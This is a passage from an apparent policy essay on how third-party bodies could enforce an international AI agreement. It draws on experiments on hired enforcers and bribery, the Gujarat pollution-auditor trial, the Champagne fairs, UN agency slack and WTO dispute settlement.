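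The 192 participants played 20 rounds in anonymous groups of four that changed every round. After ten rounds, some players had the program imposed on them, while others could hire it before each round for $2 per group. Two members were enough to cover the fee, and the program then applied to all four. A third set of players had no program but could punish each other, paying $1 to take $3 from another player. This peer punishment is a rough counterpart to threats between developers.

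The table gives averages per person per round for the last ten rounds. The costs include hiring fees, deductions, and what players spent punishing each other.

| First ten rounds | Last ten rounds | Tokens given, out of 5 | Cost of punishment | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | Program imposed | 4.57 | $1.06 | $37.28 |
| No punishment | Program for hire | 4.16 | $1.35 | $35.44 |
| No punishment | Peer punishment | 4.11 | $5.86 | $30.69 |
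| Peer punishment | Peer punishment | 2.33 | $4.74 | $22.89 |
| Peer punishment | Peer punishment and program for hire | 3.67 | $2.45 | $31.87 |

Players who started without any punishment and could then hire the program did so 85 percent of the time. Groups that hired it gave 4.74 tokens per person, and groups that failed to collect the fee gave 0.71. The groups that hired it paid more than the required $2 nine times out of ten.

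Players gave almost as much under peer punishment as they did when they could hire an enforcer, but peer punishment cost more than four times as much. They earned 15 percent more with the option to hire than with peer punishment, mainly because they wasted less money on punishing each other.

The last row of the table is the most direct evidence on whether a third party can replace threats. After ten rounds of punishing each other, these players could also hire the program, and they did so 72 percent of the time. Their spending and losses from peer punishment were $1.03 per round, compared with $4.74 for players who couldn't hire it. In groups that had hired the program, peer punishment had stopped by the 19th round, although it was still allowed and cost less. Taking a dollar from another player cost 33 cents through peer punishment and about 51 cents through the program.

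The size of the benefit is less certain. Most versions of the experiment ran in only three sessions of 12 people. Players who had peer punishment throughout earned much less in the last ten rounds than players who first had it in those rounds, and Andreoni and Gee can't explain why. The program's 40 percent advantage in the second comparison is measured against those unusually low earnings, so 15 percent is the safer estimate. The 15 percent gap had mostly closed by the last five rounds.

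### From four players to two developers

The experimenters guaranteed the penalty. The program tracked every contribution and took its deductions straight out of players' earnings, and nobody could refuse to pay or leave the group. In terms of the two-developer game, the chance of detection was 1 and the fine was certain. The experiment therefore shows that people will pay for an enforcer that works and will largely stop punishing each other once they have one, but it can't show that rival powers could build such an enforcer.

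The program was also cheap. In theory, hiring it raised each player's earnings by $25, or $100 for the group, for a fee of $2. Andreoni and Gee suggest that this price may explain why so few groups failed to raise the money. An AI inspectorate would ask for access to data centres and technical secrets, and granting it could cost a developer far more than its share of the budget. Two states also can't vote to bind a third that would rather stay out.

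The program's penalty is no longer small when there are only two parties. Suppose its rule applied to the two-developer game, in which a developer that breaks the limit alone gets 5 and its rival gets 0. To leave the breaker worse off than its rival, the program has to take 5 plus a margin. If both break the limit, each gets 1, so the margin has to be above 1 to make keeping the limit the better choice. A lone breaker therefore loses more than 6, when an ordinary fine of just over 2 would have deterred it if detection were certain. The rule keeps the penalty small in a large group because somebody else is usually cheating almost as much as the worst offender. With two developers, the rule wouldn't reduce the amount of inspection either, because the program would have to know everything that both of them did.

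Peer punishment in the laboratory also differs from threats between states. The players in *Gun for hire* met as strangers each round, so they couldn't build a reputation for punishing breaches. Andreoni and Gee cite an earlier experiment in which the same groups stayed together for 50 rounds and peer punishment did raise earnings. Two AI powers would face each other for years, which should make their threats work better than those of strangers. But the players in *Gun for hire* also couldn't take revenge on their punishers, while states can retaliate. In experiments that allow revenge, earnings fall sharply.

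All of this assumes accurate information. Andreoni and Gee also cite a study in which players received unreliable signals of what the others had given, and adding peer punishment reduced both earnings and contributions. A third-party body that only established the facts might prevent some of that damage, even if its members still did the punishing themselves.

### When the enforcer can take bribes

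Unlike a computer program, a human enforcer can be tempted. *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) describes an experiment that Muthukrishna and three colleagues published in 2017. The enforcer was a player, and the other players could pay him.

The 274 participants, recruited in Canada, played in groups of four to seven. Each round, everyone had ten points to keep or put into a pool. The software picked one player at random as leader, who could use tax money to take points from the others. It discarded any taxes the leader didn't use, so the leader couldn't keep them by choosing not to punish. In the bribery version, players could also give points to the leader. For each player, the leader then had to choose between accepting the gift, punishing, and doing nothing. The instructions used neutral language.

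The researchers varied the leader's strength and the return from the pool. A weak leader took one point from a player for each tax point spent, and a strong leader took three. Each point in the pool returned 0.3 points to every player in the poor setting and 0.6 in the rich setting.

The leader gets 0.3 or 0.6 points from each point a player puts into the pool, but gets the whole point if the player pays it as a bribe. A selfish leader therefore does better by punishing people who don't pay bribes than people who don't contribute.

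When bribery was possible, contributions fell by 25 percent, or about 1.4 of the ten points per round. Strong leaders had about twice the odds of accepting a bribe as weak leaders. In poor settings, a strong leader raised contributions when the rules prevented bribery and lowered them when the rules allowed it. In the inspection game, a heavier fine made the inspector check less often. When the enforcer can take bribes, a heavier fine lets it collect larger ones, because players will pay more to avoid the fine.

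Even when they could take bribes, strong leaders were also more likely than weak ones to punish people who put little into the pool. Muthukrishna and his colleagues take this as a sign that some leaders followed a norm of serving the group.

### Which remedies worked

The researchers tried three remedies. The first showed players how much the leader had put into the pool. The second showed them everything the leader did, including each bribe and the leader's response to it. The third forced the leader to put all ten points into the pool. The researchers modelled this rule on Singapore, which ties ministers' pay partly to the country's economic output.

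The table shows how contributions changed, in standard deviations. The first column of numbers compares the bribery game with the same game without bribes. The other three show how much each remedy changed contributions from their level in the bribery game.

| Setting | Allowing bribes | Showing the leader's contribution | Showing everything the leader does | Forcing the leader to contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
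| Poor, weak leader | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.25 |
| Poor, strong leader | −0.53 | −0.01 | +0.47 | +0.36 |
| Rich, weak leader | −0.39 | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| Rich, strong leader | −0.57 | +0.13 | +0.32 | +0.36 |

Full transparency undid most of the damage in three of the four settings, and nearly all of it in the poor setting with a strong leader. In the poor setting with a weak leader, it had no effect, and the other two remedies made things worse. Muthukrishna explains that transparency only shows people what others are doing. If the leader can't punish effectively and the pool pays little, players learn that hardly anyone contributes and how much a bribe costs. Weak leaders who had to contribute seem to have taken bribes to recover their loss.

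The figures for forced contributions are the least reliable. In such small groups, the leader's ten-point contribution gives him an unusually large stake in the pool, and the researchers doubt that the effect would be the same in a larger population. They reported the effect only in the supplement to their paper.

For an AI agreement, this suggests that members who give a body real power to punish should also see each of its findings and what it decided to do about them. They wouldn't have to publish these records. In the experiment, only the members of the group saw the leader's decisions, with the names removed. Developers worried about their secrets might accept a similar confidential record, although removing names would be pointless in an agreement with only two parties. If the body has little power, openness may do nothing to keep it honest.

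The game leaves out much of what would make a permanent body behave better or worse. Each round had a new, randomly chosen leader, so leaders had no reputation or job to protect and could not build corrupt friendships with players over years. Players had only ten points to bribe with, while a developer that expects a decisive lead could offer an inspector far more, as Bova and colleagues pointed out about private regulators.

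The software again enforced every penalty, so a strong leader could extort bribes from players who couldn't resist. A licensing office could do the same to a small AI company, but an international inspectorate could hardly extort anything from a nuclear power. Between states, a weak inspectorate is more likely to overlook a breach in return for money, jobs or political favour.

Leaders who had lived in more corrupt countries were somewhat more willing to take bribes, while those whose families came from such countries were less willing. All the participants lived in Canada, so the results offer little guidance on recruiting international inspectors.

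The researchers also asked 194 participants what kind of game they would prefer. Most wanted an enforcer who could punish, but they also wanted players to be able to offer bribes and the enforcer to be able to accept them, provided that everyone could see what happened. Parties to an AI agreement may have similar preferences, since a state that helps design an inspectorate has reason to want it to be strict with others but open to persuasion from itself.

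### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied working factories rather than a laboratory in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution in its air emissions and waste water. The state could in theory strike off an auditor who filed false reports, but regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

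Audit prices also suggest that many auditors didn't take all the measurements they reported. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the sample, cost around 40,000.

The researchers and the state regulator selected 473 plants and changed the rules for a random half of them for two years. They made four changes:

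1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit out of a central pool that they had raised for the study.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

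Near the end of the second year, the researchers also repeated readings at some of the other plants, which were still audited under the old rules. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93 percent of these plants met the legal limit, but the repeat measurements put 59 percent of them above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good, compared with 19 percent of the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

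The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent but didn't eliminate them, since the auditors' particle readings still bunched below the limit more than the repeat measurements did. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. These firms became more truthful when somebody else chose them, paid them and checked their work, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

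Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because they introduced the first three together. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. The researchers doubt higher pay alone would have achieved much, since unsupervised auditors could have kept the extra money or passed it back to their clients.

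### Where the penalties fell

Honest reports also led plants to pollute less. Six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, mostly because water pollution fell. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this difference. When the researchers cap the most extreme readings, the effect shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14. They think the high readings are genuine, because those plants had a record of violations.

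However, the share of readings within the legal limit was only 2.7 percentage points higher under the new rules, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The cleaner plants carried on as before, and the reductions seem to have come from the dirtiest ones.

The way the regulator penalized plants probably explains this. When its inspectors found pollution between 1 and 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10 percent of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off a plant's electricity. When they found more than ten times the limit, over 70 percent were. In the year before the trial, about a tenth of the plants had lost their utilities at least once. Truthful audits made heavily polluting plants more likely to suffer a penalty they already had reason to fear. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report and made little effort to comply.

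The trial's most important result for an AI agreement is that better inspection improved behaviour mainly where a breach would bring a penalty. If members punished only flagrant breaches, they could expect honest inspectors to reduce those but leave many developers somewhat over the limit. That might be acceptable for a computing cap with a wide safety margin, but not if a small breach could produce a decisive lead.

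The reforms to auditing itself are easier to copy. Members of an AI agreement could pay into a common fund, choose auditors at random and hire a separate team to repeat some of the work. Repeating the work would partly solve a problem in the Bova model, where the paymaster has to find what its regulators missed. In Gujarat, the colleges audited a different class of plants, so they had no business to lose by contradicting the auditors. But Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and re-checkers might start to collude if the system lasted longer than two years.

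Random re-checking would be less effective with only a few AI developers. If an auditor falsifies reports on ten plants and each plant has a one in five chance of a second visit, the chance of at least one second visit is about 89 percent. If an AI auditor falsifies one report on one developer, the chance is only 20 percent. With two or three developers, members should have every report re-checked, which they could probably afford. Drawing auditors by lot also works less well when there are few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, but an auditor drawn from a pool of three could expect to meet the same developer again soon and might want to stay on good terms with it.

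Some AI breaches would also be harder to measure twice than pollution. A factory that pollutes this week will probably pollute next week, so a second team can test the same chimney. Similarly, a second team could recount chips, but it couldn't observe a training run that had already finished. It would have to rely on records that the developer might have altered.

Even in Gujarat, around three plants in ten submitted no audit in a given year. Some had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, but others risked being shut down by the state government. A country that refused to let auditors into its AI projects would face no comparable risk unless other countries were prepared to penalize it themselves.

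## The merchant judges of medieval Champagne, who could not punish

The regulator in Gujarat could cut off a factory's electricity. A body set up by rival states would have no such power over its members, so it matters whether a judge can enforce promises without being able to punish anyone. Economists who think this is possible often cite the Champagne fairs, a yearly cycle of six trade fairs in four towns east of Paris. From about 1180 until the 1290s these were Europe's main international market, where Flemish and French merchants sold cloth and wool to Italians who brought spices and luxuries. By the time a customer noticed that he had been sold bad cloth as good, the merchant could be far away, where a court in Champagne could not easily reach him.

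*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) argued that a judge could keep such merchants honest just by recording who had refused to pay compensation, because other merchants would check the record and refuse to deal with anyone on it.

### A judge with a record and no force

In their model, merchants trade in pairs and never meet the same partner twice. Each trade is a prisoner's dilemma. If both merchants are honest, each earns 1, and if both cheat, each earns 0. A merchant who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β.

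If all merchants knew how everyone else had behaved, they wouldn't need a judge, because the next merchant to meet a cheat could punish him. But if they know nothing about new partners, a merchant's conduct today can't affect how anyone treats him tomorrow, and everybody cheats every time. The judge supplies the missing information in six steps:

1. Before a trade, each merchant may pay the judge a fee, Q, to learn whether the partner has an unpaid judgment.
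2. The two merchants trade.
3. If one cheats, the victim may appeal to the judge at a cost of C, but only if he paid for a query in step 1.
4. If the complaint is true, the judge orders the cheat to pay the victim an amount J.
5. The cheat pays or refuses, and nobody can force him to pay.
6. If he refuses, the judge enters the unpaid judgment in a permanent record.

In the strategy that Milgrom and his co-authors study, merchants with clean records query the judge before every trade. They deal honestly if both sides have queried and both records are clean, and otherwise they refuse to trade. They lose nothing by refusing, since a merchant with an unpaid judgment has no future business to protect and would cheat them. The judge therefore doesn't have to persuade anyone to punish a cheat at their own expense, a need that often weakens sanctions between states.

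Merchants might still try to save the fee and let others do the checking. The rule in step 3 prevents this, because a merchant who skips the query can't appeal, so his partner will cheat him. The fees also give the judge an income when there are no disputes.

In a review of the paper, *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, Almendares (2025) stresses how little information the system needs. The judge only has to publish whether a merchant has an outstanding judgment, not the merchant's trading history. Unlike grim trigger, the system also lets a merchant who has cheated keep a clean record by paying the judgment.

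### Nine future trades

Honesty lasts only if a potential cheat finds it worthwhile to deal honestly, a victim to bring a complaint, and a merchant facing a judgment to pay it. Paying an award of J costs the cheat K, which can be more than J if, for example, he has to sell land in a hurry to raise the money.

A merchant who cheated would gain α − 1 and then pay K, so K must be at least α − 1 to deter him. The victim spends C on an appeal to recover J, so J must be at least C for the appeal to be worthwhile. A merchant facing a judgment compares K with the profit from all his later trades, which he loses if he refuses to pay. Each later trade is worth 1 − Q after the fee, and with a discount factor of δ, all of them together are worth (1 − Q) × δ/(1 − δ). If δ is the chance that he will trade again, δ/(1 − δ) is the number of further trades he can expect, which is nine when δ is 0.9 and four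 when δ is 0.8.

Milgrom and colleagues give an example with very bad conditions for trade. Cheating pays seven times as much as an honest trade, the judge's fee takes a third of the profit from an honest trade, an appeal costs three times that profit, and half the value of any payment is lost before it reaches the victim. If merchants value profit from the next trade at 90% of profit from the current one (δ = 0.9), an award of three times the profit from an honest trade is just enough to keep them honest.

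| Who has to be willing | Condition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| A merchant, to trade honestly | K ≥ α − 1 | 6 ≥ 7 − 1 |
| A victim, to appeal | J ≥ C | 3 ≥ 3 |
| A cheat, to pay the award | K ≤ (1 − Q) × δ/(1 − δ) | 6 ≤ ⅔ × 9 |

If the fee rises from a third of the profit to a half, nine future trades are worth only 4.5, so the cheat would rather be put on record than pay 6. The judge could lower the award until the cheat was willing to pay it, but the victim would then receive at most 2.25, which is less than the appeal costs, and cheating would still be profitable. Victims therefore stop appealing, and the judge has nothing to record.

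Having few future partners has the same effect. If the fee stays at a third but a merchant expects only four more trades, they are worth about 2.7 to him, and he again refuses to pay. In both cases the last condition in the table fails. Because of that condition, a judge without force can never impose a penalty greater than the value of the cheat's future business, whereas a court with police can respond to a greater temptation with a heavier fine.

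When all three conditions hold, nobody cheats, so merchants pay only the query fee and never pay for appeals or lose money on transfers. But everyone might cheat instead, because if merchants expect others to cheat and ignore the judge, none of them gains by paying for a query. A new record-keeper therefore also has to convince people that others will use it.

### Bribing the judge

Milgrom and colleagues also consider a dishonest judge, who extorts money by threatening to tell a merchant's partners, falsely, that the merchant has an unpaid judgment. They assume that the judge will carry out the threat and that the victim can't warn anyone.

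Merchants can still deter such a judge if they expect one payment to lead to endless demands. A merchant will then refuse to pay, because he expects to lose all his later profits if he pays but only one trade if he refuses. The judge would lose his fee on that trade and gain nothing, so he has no reason to make the threat.

The merchant most tempted to pay is one who plans to cheat right after and ignore the judgment. In the example, he would earn about 6.7 before the bribe, which is 7 minus the fee of 1/3. If he refused, he would earn nothing today but could still expect later trades worth 6. He would therefore pay any bribe below about 0.7, and the arrangement would break down. It survives if merchants can expect ten further trades, which are worth about 6.7. Protection against this kind of extortion requires only slightly more future business than honest trade does.

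Collusion is harder to prevent. A merchant with an unpaid judgment could bribe the judge to hide it, cheat a new partner and share the proceeds with the judge. Both would gain, so neither would have a reason to stop. Milgrom and colleagues thought this was probably the hardest form of corruption to deter, and they left it unsolved.

*Who Will Monitor the Monitors?* (Guha 2012) proposes a solution to collusion between fair authorities and cheats. It depends on a rival fair and on organised groups of merchants, who can punish the authorities by moving their business there together. Losing some merchants also makes the fair less attractive to the rest, which adds to the punishment. The model also covers dishonest clients who threaten to ruin an honest judge's reputation unless he pays them.

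Competition gives a record-keeper a reason to stay honest, but under an AI agreement a record is most useful if everyone consults the same one. Two competing registers would have to share their findings, or a developer listed in one could do business with people who checked only the other.

### Who enforced contracts at the fairs

The model describes what a judge without force could do, but it is doubtful that Champagne had such judges. Milgrom and colleagues had taken the judges at the fairs to be private. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, re-examined the historical evidence and concluded that public courts enforced contracts there. The counts who ruled Champagne ran four levels of courts. By the 1170s they had also appointed officials called fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and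 imprison people.

Merchants could also go to town courts or church courts, which competed for their cases. At one fair in the town of Provins, a priory had jurisdiction for the first seven days, and its court was so popular that it usually sat until midnight on the seventh. Edwards and Ogilvie think this competition encouraged the courts to judge fairly. They also report that legal historians have found no sign of a universal merchant code in medieval Europe, and Almendares mentions the same doubt.

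Milgrom and colleagues acknowledged that the fairs used coercion, writing that officials controlled who entered and left and jailed any merchant they caught cheating. In their view, entry control replaced the query, because a merchant could assume that anyone he met at the fair had paid any judgments against him. The real puzzle was why a merchant who had already gone home would pay a judgment.

From about 1260, the wardens pursued such merchants by writing to the authorities in the place where the debtor was staying, asking them to make him pay or send him back. After at least three letters, the wardens could threaten to ban all merchants under those authorities from the fairs. In 1299, for example, they asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine who owed 1,600 livres to a merchant from Prato. The mayor heard the man's account and decided that he owed nothing, so the wardens threatened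 to ban the merchants of London, even though the debtor came from Florence.

These bans worked unevenly. London stalled the wardens for seven years and Florence for four, and merchants from Cahors attended the fairs in 1264 despite a ban. But creditors kept paying for the letters, which suggests they expected some to succeed.

Edwards and Ogilvie found no evidence that the wardens used bans to enforce merchants' contracts before about 1260, when the fairs had already flourished for eighty years. They explain why debtors paid in that period much as the model does. A debtor who absconded had to stay away from the fairs permanently, and most merchants would have lost more by doing that than by paying. But in the model he stays away because other merchants refuse to trade with him, while Edwards and Ogilvie argue that he feared the count's officers, who controlled a market he couldn't replace.

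Their account of who the judges were is the more convincing one. Their evidence doesn't affect the logic of the model, but it means we can't use Champagne as an example of a record alone keeping people honest.

Masten and Prüfer (2014), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, take a position between the two. In their model, courts and refusals to deal support different kinds of trade. Refusals to deal make courts more effective, but courts weaken refusals to deal, because people who can rely on a court will trade with a known cheat they would otherwise have avoided. They suggest that better ships and cheaper travel changed the mix of long-distance trade in ways that first favoured enforcement by merchants and later state courts. Milgrom and colleagues had instead pointed to the cost of queries, which merchants could avoid once a state could seize a debtor's property.

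Edwards and Ogilvie have had a similar dispute with the economic historian Avner Greif about the Maghribi traders, who were medieval Mediterranean merchants. By 2012, Edwards and Ogilvie held that the traders combined reputational sanctions with legal ones, according to Greif's list of the exchange, *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*. Greif rejects their reading of the evidence.

The end of the fairs shows how much enforcement depends on the enforcer's interests. The counts earned large revenues from the fairs, which gave them good reason to treat all merchants alike. In 1285 Champagne came under the French crown, which had other aims. In January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at one fair and sold their goods. Some of these merchants also received fair-bans when they couldn't pay their debts because the crown had taken their property.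 Tax revenue from five of the six fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9. Edwards and Ogilvie blame the fairs' decline mainly on such policies. An AI register hosted by a state that is competing in the AI race could decline for the same reason.

### Who could shut out an AI developer

A third-party body for AI could keep a similar record. If it found that a developer had broken a limit, it would order a remedy, such as a payment or the deletion of a model. It would list any developer that refused to comply. Chip makers, cloud providers, business customers and insurers would check the list before doing business with a developer.

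Insurers, customers and suppliers would have different reasons for refusing to deal with a listed developer. An insurer is in much the same position as a medieval merchant, because a developer that ignores safety limits is more likely to cause expensive claims. Customers might worry that the product was unsafe or that the service would suddenly stop. But a chip maker that is paid in advance loses nothing by selling to a listed developer, and it loses a large order by refusing. The body could also list suppliers that serve listed developers, so that a supplier would risk its other business. Governments could copy the rule about appeals by giving legal protection only to firms that had checked the register.

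Breaches of an AI agreement would be harder to discover than breaches in the model. A merchant who receives bad cloth knows it and can complain, whereas the people endangered by a secret training run may never hear of it. The register therefore needs inspectors, and they will miss some breaches. If they find only half of the breaches in the example above, the penalty has to double from 6 to 12 to deter cheating, and a developer will pay that much only if it expects eighteen future deals instead of nine.

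The greatest difficulty is how much a developer could gain by cheating. If a breach is worth as much as a hundred honest deals, a developer that pays the same fee will accept a penalty large enough to deter it only if it expects about 150 more deals, even when inspectors find every breach. The gain from cheating would also be highest when a developer expected a decisive lead, and it might then value future business less because it would no longer need its partners.

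The effect of a boycott depends on how much business a developer would lose and whether it could replace that business, so one supplier with no substitute may matter more than a thousand customers. Relying on a few suppliers makes a boycott easier to organise, but any one of them could break it, as could a supplier in a country that ignores the register. Milgrom and colleagues noticed a similar problem at smaller fairs, where a merchant could cheat and then return to Champagne with his right to trade there intact.

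A register is therefore most promising for companies in allied countries that share suppliers, insurers and customers, and for breaches that bring a moderate commercial advantage. If a government refused to make one of its developers comply, the members could threaten to list all the developers in that country, as the wardens threatened London's merchants. That would give the government a reason to act, but a delay of seven years, or even four, could outlast an AI pause.

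Masten and Prüfer's result suggests that some other protections could weaken a register. If a regulator promised to compensate customers for any harm, customers would have less reason to avoid a listed developer. The regulator's own penalties would have to make up for the weaker boycott.

Two rival states with few common partners don't meet the model's conditions. Each state can order the cloud providers, insurers and customers under its control to keep serving a developer that the body has listed. Firms on the other side may never have dealt with that developer. The only refusal that would hurt is the rival's refusal to keep its own limit, which the two developers could already threaten in the repeated game. The judge could still help by establishing whether a breach had occurred, but its record would add almost nothing to the penalty unless both states depended on something that outsiders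 supply, such as chips.

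## The World Trade Organization and the limits of what states delegate

A court that cannot use force may still have more power than a strong state will accept. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members, had a working appeals court for trade disputes from 1995 until December 2019. It then had too few judges to hear a case because one member had refused to approve new ones. Research on delegation helps explain why this happened and how a third-party body for AI could fail in the same way.

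### What states gain by delegating, and the controls they keep

Hawkins and colleagues treat delegation as a trade-off. States gain an organisation that can settle their disputes or make their treaty promises more believable. In return, they accept some loss from agency slack, when the body does things they don't want, and they have to write its instructions and supervise it. They have to supervise even an honest body, because they can't know it is honest without checking.

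Hawkins and colleagues expect states to delegate less when they want different things from the body, or when its voting rules don't match their power. Rival AI powers would want different things from the start, and giving every signatory an equal vote would create a mismatch between votes and power.

Members can control a body through its mandate, staff, budget, regular monitoring and, ultimately, their right to take back its authority. The mandate can state only a goal, as when a commander tells a lieutenant to take a hill, or set detailed rules, as when the commander orders a frontal assault on it at noon. Members can monitor the body by checking its work themselves or by waiting for somebody to complain, which political scientists call "police patrols" and "fire alarms" respectively.

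Autonomy is the room for independent action that remains after all these controls. A broad mandate doesn't guarantee autonomy. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, who could choose which sites to visit but had little autonomy because the United States and other Security Council members kept pressing them for particular results.

An inspector without some autonomy is useless. Suppose inspectors visit 100 sites, 20 of which are in breach, and recognise every breach. If they can report freely, every site they report as clean is clean. If the inspected states can suppress half of the bad findings, the inspectors issue 90 clean reports, of which 10, or 11 percent, hide a breach. If the states can suppress every bad finding, all 100 reports are clean and 20 percent of them are false. Since 20 percent of the sites were in breach to begin with, nobody learns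 anything from the reports.

Members therefore need enough control to stop a bad inspector without being able to silence a good one. This is hard to arrange because cutting a budget or refusing to renew a contract works equally well against both.

### Sixteen UN bodies and their members

Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, looked for features that make slack more likely. They studied sixteen UN institutions using 23 reports by the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, an independent office that evaluates UN bodies. Two people coded each report separately.

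Slack is difficult to observe, so the researchers looked for four things that members do in response to it: hiring someone to evaluate the body, creating a committee to monitor it, cutting its budget and cutting its staff. In general, they counted a body as slacking if its members had done at least two of these. They then recorded whether each body had four features:

- The leadership passes much of its authority down to separate units, which makes it easier to shift blame.
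- The secretariat controls hiring and promotion more than the members do.
- Outsiders, such as companies and campaign groups, have wide access to the body.
- The mandate is vague.

The study used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of features that regularly occur together with an outcome, rather than estimating the separate effect of each feature. It covered 17 cases, with the World Tourism Organization counted twice, before and after a reorganisation. Eleven cases showed slack, and two combinations of features covered nine of those.

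| Combination of features | Bodies with slack |
|---|---|
| Secretariat controls staffing, and outsiders have wide access | International Labour Organization, UN Industrial Development Organization, Universal Postal Union, World Tourism Organization (before its reorganisation), International Telecommunication Union, World Health Organization, UNESCO |
| Secretariat controls staffing, units have much authority, and the mandate is vague | UN Conference on Trade and Development, World Intellectual Property Organization, UNESCO |

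Control over staffing appears in both combinations. Career officials with similar training can develop shared views about what their organisation is for, while officials on loan from governments are more likely to put those governments first. The World Tourism Organization fits this explanation. After its reorganisation, the staffing rules favoured the members and it no longer counted as slacking, even though its mandate remained vague and outsiders kept wide access.

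The pattern has exceptions. Members of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime had considerable control over its staffing because they paid for many posts with money reserved for particular purposes, yet the office showed strong signs of slack. Heldt and colleagues attribute the slack partly to an incomplete merger of two older agencies, which left many functions duplicated. The Food and Agriculture Organization controlled its own staffing but showed little slack. It had a narrow mandate and increasingly hired people on short contracts, who had less time to build a position of their own.

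The study's measure of slack is a more serious limitation than these exceptions. It is based on members' reactions, and Heldt and colleagues acknowledge that members may cut a budget for other reasons or leave slack unpunished. An inspectorate that rarely inspected anyone would score zero for slack if its members were content with that. The findings are therefore better evidence of when members become dissatisfied with a body than of when it does its job badly.

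The results support giving an AI inspectorate a precise mandate and its members some control over staffing. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the body in the sample most like an AI inspectorate, had none of the four features and didn't count as slacking. But an inspector on loan from a government might spy for it, and an inspector on a short contract might want their next job at a company they inspect. Members could hire permanent inspectors and give them narrow instructions, which would at least keep the inspectors' careers from depending on the governments or companies they inspect.

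### Advice shaded to please a powerful member

A body can fail its members by favouring one of them, as well as through slack. In *A Political Economy of International Organizations*, Malis, Rosendorff and Smith model a secretariat that favours its most powerful member even though it doesn't share that member's aims.

The model's main example is the World Bank, whose staff assess development projects and recommend them to a board for a vote. In the model, the secretariat wants only more projects and a larger budget. Ordinary members care only about how much a project helps development, and the powerful member cares only about its political value. The secretariat and the ordinary members each have imperfect information about how much a project will help. The powerful member announces how it will vote, the secretariat decides whether to recommend the project, and then everyone votes.

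Suppose the powerful member has 30 percent of the votes and a project needs a majority. The secretariat needs about 29 percent of the other members' votes if the powerful member supports the project, and about 71 percent if it doesn't. So even if the powerful member bribes and threatens no one, the secretariat recommends some mediocre projects that the member likes, and recommends projects the member doesn't care for only if they are very good.

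If an AI inspectorate's findings needed a similar vote, its staff would probably bring doubtful cases against the powerful member's rivals but only the clearest cases against the member itself.

In the model, a more expert secretariat biases its advice less. When it can reliably identify good projects, the other members follow its recommendations and it no longer needs the powerful member's support. But that member then gets less from the organisation and may leave. If the secretariat has too little expertise, the other members leave instead, because its advice isn't worth their contributions. The organisation therefore keeps all its members only if the secretariat is moderately expert. The ordinary members also do better if they give the powerful member some of the votes, because the secretariat becomes reluctant to recommend projects when ordinary members hold too many.

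Malis and colleagues cite evidence that the World Bank gives more money, and gives it faster, to recipients aligned with the United States. They also cite studies that found the WTO's dispute system sometimes avoided ruling against the United States by deciding only the issues a case required. They mention one recent challenge to the view that powerful states have this kind of influence.

A model of project finance applies only loosely to a court or an inspectorate. A bank that loses its largest contributor has less to lend, while a court can still issue judgments. But a judgment against a member that has left has little effect, so the judges of an AI agreement would also have reason to keep the strongest state from leaving. Heldt and colleagues' results suggest that members should keep staff under control, but the staff with the least independence would find it hardest to resist pressure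 from that state.

### From complaint to authorised retaliation

The WTO has no inspectors who look for illegal tariffs, and it hardly needs them, because exporters notice when a customs office charges them more. A member that thinks another has broken the rules brings a complaint. A dispute between Brazil and the United States that began in 2026 shows the first steps of the complaint process.

1. The two sides hold talks. Brazil complained on 27 July about extra US duties of 25 and 12.5 percent on its goods, and the two governments met in Geneva on 25 September without reaching a settlement.
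2. The complainant asks for a panel to judge the case. Brazil did so on 24 November, and the United States objected, as the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports. An objection works only once. According to Veja's *EUA barram avanço de ação brasileira contra tarifaço de Trump na OMC* (2026), Brazil can ask again on 17 December, and the United States can't then block the panel alone.
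3. The panel reports on whether the measure breaks WTO rules. Unless one side appeals, the members adopt the report automatically, and only a consensus against it, which would have to include the winner, can stop them.
4. The loser gets a reasonable period to change its policy and reports on its progress.
5. If it doesn't comply, the two sides can negotiate compensation, or the complainant can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods.

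The WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, the treaty that sets this procedure, calls retaliation the last resort. According to Occidental College's summary of the treaty, retaliation must be equivalent to the harm the complainant suffers. If the loser thinks the complainant has asked for too much, arbitrators decide the amount.

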